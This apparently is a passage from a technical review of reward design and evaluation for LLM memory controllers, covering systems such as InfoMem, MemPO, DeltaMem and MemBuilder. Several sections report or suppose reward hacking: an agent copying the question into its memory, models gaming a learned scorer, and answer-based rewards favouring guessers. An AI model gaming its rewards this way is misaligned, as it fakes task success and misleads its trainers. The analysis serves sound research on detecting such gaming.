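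This follows from the formulas, but no one has reported it in practice. The controller's prompt prohibits removing facts during an update, which should make it less common. The figures for missing evidence can't rule it out because they count dialogue-turn identifiers, not facts. An entry could keep the identifier from session 3 after an update has removed the allergy from its text. Also scoring each session on a few older questions would penalise updates that remove the facts needed to answer them.

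### Rewarding notes that make the right answer more probable

The right answer can also provide a graded score for the notes. *InfoMem*'s agent rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each chunk of a document and answers from the final version. For a question x, a memory M and a correct answer y with |y| tokens, *InfoMem* defines the gain as

gain = (log P(y | x, M) − log P(y | x, no memory)) / |y|

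where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that the answer is the single token "Scout", which the model gives a probability of 0.02 without any memory. A memory that raises this to 0.4 has a gain of 3.0, and one that raises it to 0.8 has a gain of 3.7. Both might lead to the right answer, but the second makes it more secure.

As a safeguard, only attempts that answered correctly receive the gain. The trainer normalises the gain among those attempts, multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to their reward of 1. If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, their normalised gains are +1 and −1, so their rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, and the other six attempts get 0. The advantages are then +2.14, +1.24 and −0.56. If all eight are correct, their rewards differ only because of the gain, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.2.

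The gain had to be restricted to successful attempts. When the trainer also applied it to failed attempts, or only to them, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed partway through training. The memory in a failed attempt can make the right answer fairly probable and still mislead the agent, so the gain rewards notes that didn't work.

*Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ReMemR1, a related system that uses a simpler signal. According to *InfoMem*, ReMemR1's reward for intermediate steps depends mainly on how many words of the correct answer appear in the notes. This takes little compute but can favour irrelevant notes. For example, if the question is how many dogs Andrew has and the correct answer is "two", a note that he moved house two weeks ago contains the whole answer, while a note that he has Buddy and Scout contains none of it.

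*InfoMem* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 512 examples with each of these rewards. CorpusQA requires combining evidence from many documents, and RULER synthetic QA hides the relevant passages among irrelevant ones. All scores are percentages.

| Training | CorpusQA | LongMemEval | RULER synthetic QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Right answers only | 16.4 | 10.0 | 34.7 |
| Right answers and gain | 19.5 | 12.8 | 36.8 |
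| The same, but gain not normalised | 16.1 | 11.6 | 35.4 |
| Gain for the question instead of the answer | 18.2 | 8.0 | 26.2 |
| ReMemR1 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |

Adding the gain raised scores by 2 to 3 points on three benchmarks. On a fourth, every version scored below 0.3%, too low for a useful comparison. ReMemR1's agent also searches its own earlier notes, which may be too difficult for such a small model after so little training, so its poor scores don't isolate the effect of word counting.

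The fifth row is an observed case of gaming. The trainer rewarded notes that made the question more probable, on the theory that relevant notes should relate to the question, and the agent quickly learned to copy the question into its memory. It almost never did this when the reward was the answer-based gain.

The answer-based gain could encourage a similar shortcut, since stating an answer is the most direct way to make it probable. If the question is how many dogs Andrew has, "Andrew has two dogs" may earn a larger gain than "Andrew has Buddy and adopted Scout", although the second entry also supports questions about the dogs' names. *InfoMem* mentions a related risk, that the memory might keep whatever points to the expected answer and leave out important qualifications, but no reported experiment shows this.

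The risk is greatest when the agent knows the question while it takes notes, as in both of these systems. A controller that must write entries before it sees the question has less opportunity to tailor them to it. A designer could then average the gain over many questions, which would favour notes that help answer several of them.

*InfoMem* scores only the final memory and applies the same resulting advantage to every token in the attempt, from the first chunk to the answer. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit to separate steps.

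Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPO*, do score each step. Their agent answers questions by searching an encyclopedia or the web. At every step it rewrites a short memory, and at the next step it sees only that memory and the latest exchange. The reward for the memory at step t is

R_t = P(answer | memory at step t) − P(answer | everything before step t)

where P is a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If everything before the step supports the answer with a value of 0.60 and the memory with 0.55, the reward is −0.05. A memory that drops the key fact and supports it with only 0.20 gets −0.40. The subtraction separates keeping information from finding it, so the agent doesn't lose reward for a memory with little in it when its searches have found little.

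The trainer normalises these rewards over all steps and attempts in the group to give each memory an advantage. It adds this to the final-answer advantage for the memory's tokens, while all other tokens receive only the final-answer advantage. If a failed attempt has a final-answer advantage of −0.58 but its memory at step 4 has an advantage of +1.20, training reinforces that memory at +0.62 and discourages the rest. Attempt B in the opening example is a case where this kind of distinction is necessary.

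Li and colleagues therefore reward good notes in failed attempts, although doing so made training collapse in the *InfoMem* experiments. Several differences between the methods might explain the different outcomes. MemPO applies its extra advantage only to the memory tokens, subtracts what the agent already knew from the reward, and starts with a larger model and about 10,000 example trajectories. No experiment tests which of these differences matters.

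MemPO's main comparison gives little information about its credit assignment. MemPO averaged 37.6 F1 on tasks that combine two to ten questions, against 30.5 for an agent trained with GRPO, but the GRPO agent had no memory and kept its full history in context. Li and colleagues also trained an agent with the same memory using plain GRPO. MemPO did better, but they present this result only as a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also show that the answer becomes more probable over MemPO's first ten steps and less probable with plain GRPO. This confirms that training increased the quantity it rewarded, which is weaker evidence for the method than an improvement in its answers.

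The paper acknowledges that comparing memories from different steps introduces bias, because a memory written after one search isn't directly comparable to one written after eight. Subtracting the earlier probability reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing the bank with a target

*DeltaMem* does not use questions in its main memory reward, arguing that they can't cover every entry in a session and that the answer model is too unreliable to be the only signal. Its training data are synthetic. A language model invents a user and a series of events, writes the memory operations each event should cause, and then writes a matching dialogue, so the correct memory bank after each session is known.

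The reward compares banks instead of operations, so an ADD and an UPDATE that leave equivalent text can score equally well. It works as follows:

1. Remove the entries that the two banks have in common, which leaves the controller's differences and the target's differences.
2. Pair up the remaining entries by similarity of meaning, and discard weak pairs.
3. Score each pair by the share of the target entry's keywords that the controller's entry contains.
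4. Divide the total score by the number of entries left in the controller's bank to get precision, and by the number left in the target to get recall.
5. Combine precision and recall into F1.

In session 20, the target bank keeps Buddy's allergy and gains an entry about Dr Lee. The next table applies the procedure to several possible changes, assuming the controller words its entry slightly differently but includes every keyword.

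| Controller's change | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds Dr Lee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds Dr Lee and an entry about a greeting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Replaces the allergy with Dr Lee, all pairs allowed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Replaces the allergy with Dr Lee, unexpected updates excluded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows a safeguard against reward hacking. *DeltaMem* discards pairs that come from an update the target didn't call for, so a controller can't earn credit for new information that it wrote over something else. A controller that overwrites the allergy now loses the reward in session 20, where it made the mistake, even if nobody ever asks about the allergy. The formula still treats overwriting the allergy the same as changing nothing, although only overwriting destroys a fact. All the operations in a session also share the same reward.

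Counting keywords can give credit for false entries. If the keywords are "Buddy", "vet" and "Lee", the entry "Buddy no longer sees his vet, Dr Lee" contains all three, and may be close enough in meaning to the target to be paired with it. A correct entry that calls Dr Lee an animal doctor loses a third of the score. The formula makes both errors possible. The larger limitation is that real conversations have no target bank. The language model that wrote the data selected the details to remember, and the reward penalises any other useful detail as an unnecessary entry.

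In *DeltaMem*'s comparisons, the system beat the existing memory products both before and after training, so some of its lead comes from the agent's design rather than the reward.

### Training a model to score each step

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed formulas with a trained scorer. The agent answers a question by searching a bank of past events. After each search, it either adds a note to its working memory or skips the results, and eventually it stops. A separate model reads the complete attempt, along with the correct answer and the passages containing the evidence, and scores every action.

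The scorer learns in two stages. In the first, rules produce example scores by measuring recall of the labelled evidence. A search gets credit for finding passages that the working memory doesn't yet cover, and a note gets credit for drawing on them. These rules check whether a note points to the right passage, but not whether it describes the passage accurately. In the second stage, a reasoning model scores the same attempts, and preference training teaches the scorer to favour the reasoning model's scores over those from the rules. The method always treats the reasoning model's scores as correct, so the scorer will also learn that model's mistakes.

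Both stages need labelled evidence. LoCoMo has these labels, but ordinary conversations don't, so someone has to add them before the method can use a new data source.

The scores for separate steps don't become separate advantages. The trainer first averages them within each type of action, then averages across the types:

R = mean over action types of (mean score of the actions of that type)

In this formula, each type's scores range from 0 to 1. GRPO-style normalisation turns R into one advantage, which every token in the attempt receives. As with AgeMem, a poor note in a good attempt is still reinforced. Unlike AgeMem's reward, R reflects the quality of the steps, so two attempts with equally correct answers can receive different rewards.

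Averaging by type also gives more weight to each action of a rarer type. In an attempt with five searches, four notes, one skip and one stop, a note that scores 0 instead of 1 lowers R by 0.06, while the same drop in the skip's score lowers it by 0.25. Only the types that occur enter the average, so an agent could raise R by avoiding a type on which it does badly. If its skips average 0.5 and everything else averages 0.9, R is 0.8 with skips and 0.9 without them. To avoid skips, the agent would have to add a note after every search, which helps only if the scorer is lenient about unnecessary notes.

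On LoCoMo, the system reached an F1 of 61.0, compared with 58.7 for Mem-T, the best of the other trained systems in the comparison. Wang and colleagues used the same data split as Mem-T, but their system also stores each event in four searchable forms, so we can't tell from the F1 difference how much the scorer contributed.

The agent could learn to game the scorer. R contains no term for whether the final answer is right, so an attempt with a wrong answer can still earn a high reward if the scorer rates its steps highly. The scorer has access to the correct answer and evidence, so it should be harder to fool than a judge given only the notes. But it learned from a fixed set of past attempts, and the agent may later produce notes unlike any in that set. In Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the models exploited such weaknesses in their judge. A designer could reduce the risk by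 keeping a reward for right answers alongside the step scores and regularly checking the scorer against human judgements of the agent's newest attempts.

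## Testing whether a trained controller remembers well

A rising reward curve shows that a controller has become better at earning its reward, but not necessarily at remembering. Testing its memory means varying what was fixed during training (the answer model, the kinds of question and the source of the conversations) and then reading the memory bank itself. The tests below follow that order, roughly from least to most laborious. Each should also be run on the untrained controller with the same prompts, because a weakness that existed before training can't be attributed to the reward.

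### Change the answer model

The task reward scores notes through one answer model, so the controller may learn to write for that model in particular. Swapping the model needs no new banks, only new answers. Shen and colleagues had four models answer from the banks that MemBuilder's trained Qwen3-4B controller had built. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B trained as the controller |
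|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 84.23 | 81.51 | 74.61 | 81.12 |
| LongMemEval | 85.75 | 82.50 | 75.00 | 83.00 |
| PerLTQA | 93.14 | 91.83 | 83.93 | 91.19 |

GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions during training, so none of the four models here had been used to answer from these notes before. Claude and GPT-4.1 both do well, which is good evidence that the notes' usefulness doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores lower, but a small model answers worse from any notes. Its lower scores would be a warning only if switching to it caused a much larger drop with these notes than with another system's.

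The last column is harder to interpret. The model answers questions 6.5 to 8 points better after training, although it was trained to write memories, not to answer questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that training aligned the structure of the memory with the way the model reasons. If so, the model would find its own memories especially easy to use. But training also gave the model practice at reading, because every input contained up to 20 old entries beside the new session and the model had to work out which of them mattered. A general improvement in reading would produce the same gain.

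Testing both versions of Qwen3-4B on another system's notes would separate the two explanations. If the trained version is still about 6.5 points ahead, it reads notes better in general, but if its lead nearly disappears, it mainly reads its own notes better. The other notes should not come from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the controller learned to imitate that model's examples. *MemLife* (2026), which studies memories of video, uses a related design, training the writer and the reader separately and together. Training the writer still improved accuracy when the reader was already trained.

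If only the model that wrote the notes can use them well, this does little harm while the same model also answers the questions. It becomes a problem when an operator replaces the answer model or a person has to check the notes.

### Run the answer model with an empty memory

The answer model may answer some questions without memory because it knows the answer, guesses it or infers it from the wording of the question. Only a run with an empty memory bank shows how often this happens. Under the control prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), the model should try general knowledge but may also reply that it lacks the information. That option can lower the empty-memory score and make the memory look more useful than it is. Keeping the main prompt and removing only the memory entries is safer.

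A run that supplies exactly the right entries gives the upper limit. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small answer model got 0% right with no memory and 74.7% with only the required fact. An agent with a limited memory got 36.3%. In 12.7% of that agent's queries, the model received the required fact but still answered wrongly, so about four-fifths of the failures were due to the memory.

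The control matters most when training has also changed the reader. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter writer to keep short notes for a reader, a second model that extracted information from scientific papers one chunk at a time. The writer's reward for revising the notes was the resulting change in the reader's score on the current and later chunks. They then gave the trained writer's notes to six readers. The table shows F1 for grouping mentions of the same entity, with and without the notes. The reader sees the current chunk in both cases.

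| Reader | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, used in training | 40.0 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | 5.5 |
| Nemo-12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |
| One 8B model trained to write and read | 44.7 | 44.9 | 0.2 |

Every reader benefits, but the gain is largest with the reader that supplied the reward, which hints that the controller is partly fitted to that reader. The jointly trained system in the last row scores 44.9, almost the same as the 44.5 for Qwen3-8B, and without the empty-memory run the two would look equally good at remembering. But Qwen3-8B gains 10 points from its notes, while the jointly trained system gains almost nothing because joint training taught its reader to manage without them. The jointly trained system's notes did add 2.6 points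 on a second task, finding relations between entities.

A tester should report the empty-memory score for each type of question, because an empty memory bank helps on some types. LoCoMo's adversarial questions are about things the conversation doesn't contain, so a model that always replies "not mentioned" would get them all right.

### Ask kinds of question that the reward never contained

Memory-R1 leaves LoCoMo's adversarial questions, 446 of 1,986, out of both its training and test sets. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) also omits them, saying that most of the systems it compares don't support them. A controller can therefore write false entries without being tested on the questions most likely to expose them. Shen and colleagues included these questions, and MemBuilder answered 90.6% correctly. Plain search over the dialogue got 85.1%, so much of that score doesn't require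 a trained controller. If scores fell on adversarial questions while rising on ordinary ones, that would suggest the system had been trained to answer when it should decline.

Mem-α's training leaves out conflict resolution, where a later statement replaces an earlier one. If no question depends on which of two statements is current, the only drawback of keeping both is a longer memory. To test conflict resolution, an evaluator can state a fact, change it several sessions later and ask for the current version. However, Wang and colleagues found in their *CMI-Mem* experiments that a strong answer model could override facts planted in memory that contradicted its general knowledge, which would spoil the test. Personal facts, such as a new address, avoid this problem because the answer model has no prior knowledge of them.

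A missing kind of question also affects what the controller keeps. Suppose a 2,000-token conversation contains 40 facts, including Andrew's allergy to penicillin, which takes 20 tokens to store. The reward depends on five questions, each about a different fact. Under Mem-α's length term at β = 0.05, storing the allergy lowers the reward by 0.0005. If the question writer chooses facts at random, the allergy comes up one time in eight and a right answer adds 0.2, so keeping it adds 0.025 on average, 50 times the length penalty. Asking about only a few facts is therefore not a serious problem in itself. But if the question writer asks about hobbies and travel and never about health, storing the allergy adds nothing and still lowers the reward by 0.0005 every time.

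GRPO can turn even random questions against the allergy. Suppose that one attempt in a group of four drops it and the attempts are otherwise equal:

- When a question asks about the allergy, the attempt that dropped it gets an advantage of −1.73.
- When no question does, the length term alone separates the attempts, and the one that dropped it gets +1.73.

With the question appearing one time in eight, the average is +1.30. Training then favours forgetting the allergy, even though remembering it has the higher expected reward. This is a worst case, because real attempts usually differ in other answers too, and those differences would be much larger than 0.0005. Still, how often a question comes up is a poor guide to how much it matters. In Du's example of a medical triage agent, a missed allergy could be life-threatening.

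Wang and colleagues point out that facts outside the training questions may receive little or no learning signal, even if the trainer writes many more questions of the same kinds. For example, in their own results, training a controller only on question answering raised its LongMemEval score from 53.25% to 56.50%, but its score on questions about user preferences fell from 70.37% to 59.26%. The preference scores correspond to 19 and 16 right answers out of 27, a difference too small to rely on. A second version of the system, which also retrieved the original dialogue, fell from 17 right answers to 11 on these questions.

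They then added a reward that uses no questions and instead compares numerical representations of the text. It is highest when a new entry relates to the current session in a way the existing memory doesn't cover. Training with both rewards scored 67.00%, beat the question-answering reward alone on all six question types, and brought the preference score back to 70.37%. Training with the new reward alone scored 45.00%, worse than no training. Broader coverage appears to have helped only when combined with a reward for useful answers.

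A designer can apply this test by withholding whole kinds of question from training, such as questions about health, standing instructions and requests to forget. A controller that improves on the familiar kinds but gets worse on the withheld ones has learned which topics the training questions tend to cover.

### Test on other data and report results by question type

*DeltaMem* points out that Memory-R1 was trained directly on LoCoMo, the benchmark used for its main results. Separate training and test questions prevent the model from memorising answers, but it can still learn LoCoMo's style of conversation and the short form of its reference answers. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* warns more generally that policies trained on final answers may exploit regularities in a benchmark.

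*Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of Memory-R1. On LoCoMo, Memory-R1's judge score was 38.1, slightly above Mem0's 36.4 but well below the 62.7 in the original paper. Its F1 was only 5.5, which suggests that its replies were much longer than the trained answer model was meant to give, so differences in set-up may explain much of the gap from the original result. On the standard version of LongMemEval, Memory-R1 scored 45.6, five points below a model that read the whole history, but used about an eighth of the tokens. On a version with much longer histories, it scored 29.0, against 12.2 for the model reading the whole history. A memory bank seems to be most useful when the history no longer fits in the context window.

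Transfer to new data also needs the right baseline. Tang and colleagues tested their writer, trained on scientific papers, on website privacy policies. They conclude that it transfers, since it beat the other systems in their comparison. The untrained writer gives a less favourable picture:

| Documents | No external memory | Untrained writer | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 39.2 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
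| Privacy policies | 34.5 | 38.4 | 39.2 |

Training added 13.5 points of F1 on the familiar documents and 0.8 on the new ones. Notes help with privacy policies, but the untrained writer's notes already provided nearly all of that benefit. Brevity did transfer to the new documents, where the trained writer's notes were 30% shorter.

An average can also conceal opposite changes. He and colleagues trained three versions of an answer model on different questions, keeping the training method and the rule-built memory banks the same. One version used 152 LoCoMo questions, another used 60 from LongMemEval, and the third used both sets. These are their F1 scores on LongMemEval:

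| Question type | Questions | Untrained | LoCoMo only | Both | LongMemEval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated knowledge | 64 | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.147 | 0.123 |
| Several sessions | 118 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Assistant's statements | 39 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| User's preferences | 20 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.177 |
| User's statements | 55 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
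| Time | 119 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| All | 415 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

Training on LoCoMo raised the average by 0.006. The score for questions about the assistant's statements rose by 0.057, while the score for questions about time, the largest group, fell by 0.012. He et al. conclude that the choice of training questions affects which skills improve more than it affects the overall score. They don't claim the individual differences are statistically reliable, and some are probably noise, since each type has only 20 to 119 questions. The experiment also trained the reader, so it shows only that a controller might specialise in the same way.

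Breaking scores down by question type can also expose mistakes. In He and colleagues' overall results on LoCoMo, the version trained on both sets scores higher than the one trained on LoCoMo alone, but averaging their scores by question type reverses the ranking.

One task can account for most of a controller's lead on a benchmark. On MemoryAgentBench, which has four categories, CMI-Mem's 4B controller leads a MemBuilder controller retrained without its supervised warm-up by 11.1 points overall. About 9.6 of those points come from one category, learning from examples, and the lead there comes entirely from a classification task on which CMI-Mem scores 83.6 and the other controller 4.2. CMI-Mem can look up the original dialogue with its labelled examples, and a version of the same design that prompts a larger model without training it scores at least as well on that task. The reward may therefore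 have had little to do with the lead.

*DeltaMem* is more encouraging because it trained on synthetic conversations and tested on benchmarks made by others. On PersonaMem, which tests how well a system follows a user's changing preferences, training raised the 8B controller's score from 57.1 to 63.6. Its score for suggesting new ideas rose by 15.4 points, but its score for applying preferences to new situations fell by 2.3.

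### Inspect the memory bank

An agent can answer correctly even when its memory bank is poor, and *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. The benchmark has 3,065 long conversations between a user and an agent, with human-checked labels for what the agent should store, replace and remove. It was used to test 20 general-purpose models, none trained specifically as a memory controller, so the results provide a baseline for trained controllers but don't show what training does.

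The first thing to measure is evidence recall, the share of important facts that the bank contains. The 16 open-weight models stored only 15.1% of the expected entries on average, and the four proprietary models 18.3%. Kimi-K3, the best model at answering questions, got 74.9% right while storing only 18.6% of the expected entries. This is possible because each conversation has only about 20 questions, while the reference bank has more than 300 entries. High accuracy with low recall suggests that the questions cover too few of the facts. AgeMem also checks the bank directly, using the supporting facts that HotpotQA lists for each question. Its judge gives a single score for coverage and relevance, so a middling result could mean either missing facts or clutter. Separate scores would be more useful.

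Next come answers and entries without support. In *DyadMem*, 7.9% of Kimi-K3's right answers had no basis in the memories it retrieved. For Qwen3-4B the figure was 27.4%, and this was enough to change a ranking:

| Model | Right answers | Right and supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-4B scores higher because it answers more often, although Qwen3.5-9B was better at storing, updating and retrieving memories, so an answer-based reward would favour the model that guesses. These figures depend on a judge model, which agreed with people about correctness in 86.5% of cases. Tao and colleagues did not check its verdicts about support in the same way, so small differences in the support column mean little.

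An answer can be supported by a memory entry that is itself false, so a person should also check a sample of entries against what the user said. Finding the statement somewhere in the conversation is not enough, because the assistant may have made it up. In MemReader's results on HaluMem, most of the assistant's false statements ended up in memory. Even if 100 randomly chosen entries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

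Deletions need their own test because a wrongly deleted entry is no longer in the bank to be checked. Tao and colleagues gave each model a correct bank, the latest session and the correct new entries, then checked which old entries it removed. On average, 84.1% of deletions by open-weight models and 78.1% of those by proprietary models were wrong. The scoring requires an exact match with the labels, so it may count some harmless deletions as errors. Even so, the error rates are high enough to justify logging every deletion and keeping a recoverable copy. If a larger share of a trained controller's deletions are wrong than before training, that is a warning sign even if its answers have improved.

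### Keep the system running for longer than it trained

An update that looks safe in a single session can be unsafe over a year. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving a detail, the chance that the detail survives is 67% after 20 rewrites and 36% after 50. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, contrast this gradual loss with ordinary document search, where a mistake affects one lookup and leaves the documents intact. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives the first summary of a conversation but disappears by the third.

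Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect with models that write down lessons from past tasks. GPT-5.4 worked on puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. After each batch, it revised its lessons using the correct solutions. The table covers 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, over ten runs:

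| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After 1 pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 |
| After 10 passes | 38.5% | 20 |

The 33 in the first row is partly a result of choosing puzzles that the model could solve, so some decline in the last column was expected. That choice can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first pass and the tenth. In a separate experiment with 19 puzzles, revising the lessons after every puzzle reduced accuracy from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round, while writing them from all the puzzles at once kept it at 100%. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

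Agents with full control over their own memory improved first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

If testing had stopped at the peak, memory would have appeared to help all four models. By step 400, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better with memory than without it.

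These models stored general lessons, which are easier to distort than facts such as a dog's name. None had been trained to manage memory through reinforcement learning, and it is an open question whether such training slows or speeds up the decline. Factual memories show signs of the same problem. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models rarely invented memories in normal use but did so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. In *DeltaMem*'s tests on HaluMem, every system's accuracy fell as sessions accumulated, though longer histories are also harder to search.

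A long-run test should repeat the same questions about early facts at regular intervals, such as every ten sessions, and record the size of the memory bank each time. It should also include an agent that keeps the raw conversations and never rewrites them. In several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, keeping the raw records worked about as well as distilling lessons from them. If the trained controller does better than that agent at first but worse later, its updates are losing information.

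### From symptoms to causes

Some failures are visible in an agent's behaviour before anyone inspects its memory bank. *MemLife* trained a reader that could search its memory for up to ten rounds. Without a penalty for using up the rounds, it always used all ten, much as mem-agent stalled to collect format rewards. The table starts with that symptom. It lists the most likely causes to check first, but most of the symptoms can have others.

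| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses every turn it is allowed | Format or search rewards add up, and running out of turns costs nothing | Compare the number of turns in solved and unsolved attempts |
| Scores drop sharply with a new answer model | One reader supplied the whole task reward | Try several readers on this bank and on another system's |
| An empty bank scores almost as well | The reader learned the task itself, or the questions are guessable | Report the gain over empty memory for each question type |
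| Whole kinds of fact are missing | No training question needed them, and the length term favoured dropping them | Ask withheld kinds of question and measure evidence recall |
| The average rises while one question type gets worse | A few question types dominated training | Report scores and question counts by type, on other data too |
| The system answers questions about things the user never said | Training had no unanswerable questions, or the content check accepted unconfirmed statements | Ask adversarial questions and trace entries to the user's messages |
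| The bank is nearly as long as the conversations | Right answers outweigh the length term, as on SQuAD in Mem-α | Compare the bank with the source text for length and copied passages |
| Early facts fade over many sessions | Rewards covered short histories or only the newest session | Repeat old questions at intervals and compare with the raw record |
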